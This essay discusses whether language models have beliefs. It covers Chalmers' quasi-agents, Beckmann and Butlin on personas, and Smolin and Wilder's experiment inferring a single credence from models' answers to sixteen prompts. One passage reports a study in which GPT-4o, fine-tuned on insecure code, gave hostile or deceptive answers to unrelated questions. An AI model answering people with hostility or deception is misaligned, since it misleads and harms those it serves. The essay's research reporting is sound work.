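The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the language models we talk to are "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". He uses the prefix to leave open whether these are real beliefs. He thinks the quasi-beliefs belong to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation, and not to the abstract model or the computers that run it.

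In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give reasons to doubt that beliefs belong to the model, a running model or the hardware. A model in the strict sense is a mathematical function that does not change during a conversation. A running model behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs describes it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because different servers may compute successive replies in one conversation, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

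The argument for assigning credences to conversations rather than to the model is strong when those credences are averages over writers. A phrase typical of writer A raised the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.76 by giving that writer more weight. If the model itself held both credences, they would be incompatible, whereas if each conversation has its own, they conflict no more than the credences of two people who have heard different evidence. But a sensible believer would not become more confident in a claim because of a turn of phrase.

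Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about what happens when a service switches to another model during a conversation. He thinks the same entity can continue. They think a new one takes over, because a model predicts each token using intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began to write the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

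Beckmann and Butlin also give this answer to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting partner in a conversation an illusion. Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. They reply that Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions when it predicts the 102nd token.

Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers gives too little importance to characters. They define a persona as a stable profile of behaviour, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, that one can recognise in other conversations. They cite an account by Marks and colleagues in which base training teaches a model many personas and post-training shifts the weight towards one, the helpful assistant. In pooling terms, post-training brings the model closer to a dictatorship, where one opinion gets all the weight.

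Suppose the assistant persona has a weight of 0.9 and would answer "yes" with probability 0.6, while every other character would do so with probability 0.2. The model's probability of "yes" is then $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.2=0.56$. If either 0.6 or 0.56 is a credence that some character holds, it is the assistant's 0.6. The 0.56 also reflects characters unlike the assistant.

Personas are worth taking seriously partly because narrow training can change a model's apparent outlook on many subjects at once. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. But a model can also play a role, such as Charles Darwin, while its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same.

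Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B with a long conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious. They altered the stored intermediate results for the model's own earlier words but left the text unchanged. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a language model every time with the altered results and a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original ones. So the character depended on more than the words of the conversation, at least in this one model.

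If a change of persona is a change of believer, one conversation can contain two believers. Beckmann and Butlin consider the comparison with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his skull. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say that one man lived through the accident. A stronger objection to counting two believers is that the new persona can use everything the model worked out under the old one, just as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the conversation contains one believer or two. They also consider the view that a persona is the same mind wherever it appears in a given model. On that view, a credence about polio could belong to the assistant in thousands of conversations at once, but only if the assistant gave roughly the same figure in all of them.

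### Is belief whatever predicts behaviour?

In a summary that Smolin and Wilder quote, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman say that, for interpretationists, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are "predicted sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an earlier version by Daniel Dennett, for whom any system that we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It also quotes Ruth Marcus's related view that to believe something is to be disposed, in the right circumstances, to act as if it were so.

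Interpretationism is attractive mainly because we already judge other people's beliefs by their behaviour. We see a neighbour take an umbrella and say that she expects rain, without examining her brain. The same standard would apply to a model, so it wouldn't matter whether its credence had started as an average.

Goldstein and Lederman attribute beliefs and desires to particular conversations, because a model's behaviour varies too much across all its conversations. They predict what an assistant will do by supposing that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue the goals in its prompt. Beckmann and Butlin object that this misses characters that users can reach without asking for them, such as one that describes itself as conscious. They think a small set of personas would predict more and still be simple enough to use.

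Interpretationism excludes many base models by its own standard, even though critics often find it too generous. We could suppose that a base model has a credence of 0.55 in a claim and wants to tell the truth, or that it continues texts as their writers would. The second hypothesis describes the model better because it also predicts the jokes, advertisements and misspellings. A hypothesis about beliefs is more likely to be the better description of an assistant that answers questions and makes recommendations.

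List stops short of interpretationism. He agrees that if we need to treat something as an agent to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it is one, just as physicists have grounds for believing in gravity. But he takes successful prediction as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Suppose someone recorded a person's answers to a million questions in a table. We could predict the table's answers by treating it as that person. An interpretationist who looked only at the answers might have to call the table a believer, while List could reply that the table has no goals and does not act. On either view, it matters how well we can predict what models do by attributing a belief to them.

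### One number for sixteen answers

If a model has a degree of belief about an unknown fact, that one number should explain its answers to many different questions about the fact. Smolin and Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains.

The medical cases were profiles of people from an American health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the person had chronic kidney disease. The social cases were transcripts of unfinished games of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to find out who the werewolves are. The unknown fact was whether a certain player was a werewolf. The scientific cases were descriptions of survey experiments with two conditions, and the model had to judge whether the average result would be higher in the first.

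Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a probability as a number, and two asked the model to choose among five options, for example from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard for acting. Four set the lowest probability at which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four stated how many times worse it would be to miss a real case than to act on a false alarm. Every prompt told the model to write out its reasoning first, so the experiment measured final answers rather than next-token probabilities.

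The last three kinds of prompt present the same choices in different words. Suppose a bet gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. For someone with a credence of $z$, its expected gain is $zr-(1-z)$, which is positive when

$$z>\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

With $r=4$, the bet is worth taking when the credence is above 20%. So a model should make the same decision whether a prompt tells it to screen anyone whose risk is at least 20% or tells it that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

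Smolin and Wilder assumed that each model had one hidden number $z$ for each case and that the chance of a "yes" to prompt $j$ depended on it as follows:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

The chance of a "yes" therefore always rises with $z$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine where it passes one half and how sharply it rises. The probability that the model reported could vary at random, but its average had to equal $z$. The researchers estimated these relations on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from a model's three answers about probability to predict its 13 decisions, and inferred $z$ from the decisions to predict the answers about probability.

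The predictions were good for the most capable models. They put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case, or a more flexible relation between $z$ and the answers, made no detectable difference.

In a harder test, the researchers predicted kinds of decision that they had not used to estimate the relations. They estimated the relations from two of the three ways of presenting a choice and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, or held out both a presentation and a domain. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, with nearly all pairs in the right order and roughly 60% to 80% of the variation explained, but became much worse for weaker models.

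The weaker models also treated equivalent choices differently. Many needed a higher $z$ to act when a prompt described the choice as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that avoiding bets could reflect a dislike of risk and need not be irrational. They think even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, since the models' answers vary together, but that these may not take the form of probabilities.

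### Whose belief did the experiment find?

Smolin and Wilder then looked at whether the inferred belief belonged to the model or to a particular conversation. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each domain and had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case, without asking for a probability. After each piece, they asked for the probability five times, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

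If the model itself held one stable credence about a case, its figure shouldn't depend much on which piece of reasoning came before it. If the reasoning fixed the belief completely, the five figures given after the same piece would be identical. The result was in between, with about half of the variation in a model's figures for the same case coming from differences between the pieces of reasoning and the other half remaining among answers that followed the same piece.

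For each case, the researchers also collected answers to all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece helped to predict answers that followed another, so conversations with the same model tended to have similar beliefs. Predictions usually improved, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same piece. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish one conversation's beliefs from the model's.

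This supports Chalmers only in part. A doctor who assessed the same patient on two mornings, having forgotten the first assessment by the second, might also reach 20% on one and 35% on the other, and we would say that one doctor's opinion varied. But she could usually compare her two conclusions and settle on one, while a model cannot compare its conclusions from two conversations unless somebody brings them together. The researchers did not try to change the model's persona in the prompts, so the test provides no evidence about characters. They also did not run it on GPT-5.6 Terra.

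### Why one number need not be an average

The experiment gives good evidence against one way of understanding the averaging account, on which the model answers each prompt as a newly chosen writer would. Suppose 30% of the writers were certain that a patient was ill and the rest were certain that he was not. The average credence would be 0.3, but the model's decisions would look quite different from those of a single person with a credence of 0.3.

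| Gain if the patient is ill, with 1 point at risk | Lowest credence at which the bet pays | One person with a credence of 0.3 | A newly chosen writer for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | declines | accepts 30% of the time |
| 4 points | 20% | accepts | accepts 30% of the time |
| 9 points | 10% | accepts | accepts 30% of the time |
| 19 points | 5% | accepts | accepts 30% of the time |

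Writers who are certain make the same choice whatever the odds, so if one were picked at random for each bet, bets would be accepted equally often at any odds. A single decision-maker accepts a bet only when the odds are good enough given how strongly they believe the claim. Smolin and Wilder found that weak models' tendency to act rose only loosely with the inferred belief, while stronger models came progressively closer to acting on a threshold. The strong models therefore behaved more like one person who is 30% sure than like a crowd in which 30% are certain.

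But a model could average the writers' opinions first and then act on the result, as the health minister did. It would then make the same decisions as someone who got 0.3 from a medical formula or from her own experience with patients. The hidden number in the experiment summarises how a model's answers fit together, and it would fit them equally well whatever its source. So a single number is evidence of a single belief-like state, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that state.

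The model's answers in these cases are unlikely to be simple averages of existing opinions. The writers of the training text had probably formed no opinion about a particular player in a game of Werewolf, as with Potash's textile plant. A model could have estimated what they would say or worked out the answer from the transcript, and it was prompted to reason before it answered.

To find out whether the number is an average, researchers would have to know what the writers thought. They could train a model on invented texts, as Andreas did, in which half the writers treat a claim as 20% likely and half as 60% likely, and then offer the model bets on the claim. If the model averages the writers' opinions, it should bet as though the claim were 40% likely. A second model, trained on texts in which three quarters of the writers said 60% and the rest 20%, should bet as though it were 50% likely.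 Smolin and Wilder could not run this check because nobody has listed the writers, or their opinions, in the text their models learned from.

### Telling an average from a believer

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes four conditions for treating a state of a model as a belief. The state should be accurate where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different domains, and typically help to produce the system's behavior. Averages are often accurate, so accuracy cannot distinguish a believer from an average, and the other three conditions suggest more useful tests.

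A believer should give stable answers however a question is worded. If the minister is 50% confident that polio will be gone by 2030, her answers should fit that number whether she is asked if it will be gone, if it will still exist, or what odds she would accept. A base model's answers may not fit together, because each wording draws on different writers. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study did well on a test like this. But stability is not enough for belief, since a printed table of probabilities is also stable.

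New evidence about one question should also change a believer's answers to related questions. If the minister learns that the vaccination campaign has run out of money, she should become less confident that polio will be gone by 2030 and more confident that children will need the vaccine in 2031. Her opinion about whether a certain railway will open on time should stay the same. The earlier average over an optimist and a pessimist would shift on the railway too, because the news would give more weight to the pessimist, who also doubts that the railway will open on time. An average can therefore link two unrelated questions because the same writers tend to be hopeful or doubtful about both.

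This test needs prompts that report news without suggesting a gloomy or cheerful author, or the two kinds of revision would be hard to tell apart. Smolin and Wilder's second branching test partly resembles it, because different reasoning about a case changed a model's reported probabilities and its decisions together. But all 16 prompts were about the same unknown fact, so the test did not show whether a revision changed the model's probabilities for other facts. A model would also have to keep the revision in new conversations before we could say that the model itself had changed its mind.

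Finally, a believer acts on the number it reports. A model that puts a patient's risk at 30%, then bets on it at 2 to 1 but refuses at 4 to 1, is not using 30% in either decision. Smolin and Wilder cite a study by Pal and colleagues that found language models' actions did not match their stated confidence. In their own study, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, acted at thresholds closest to those in the prompts.

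These decisions were answers to hypothetical questions about medical tests and bets, so nothing was at stake for patients or models. The prompts also supplied the goals by stating the costs or the odds. This doesn't count against the beliefs being the models' own, because a model can use its own belief to serve somebody else's goal, as an accountant does. A more demanding test would give a model a real budget and a task that lasts for weeks, record the probabilities it states along the way, and check whether its spending follows them.
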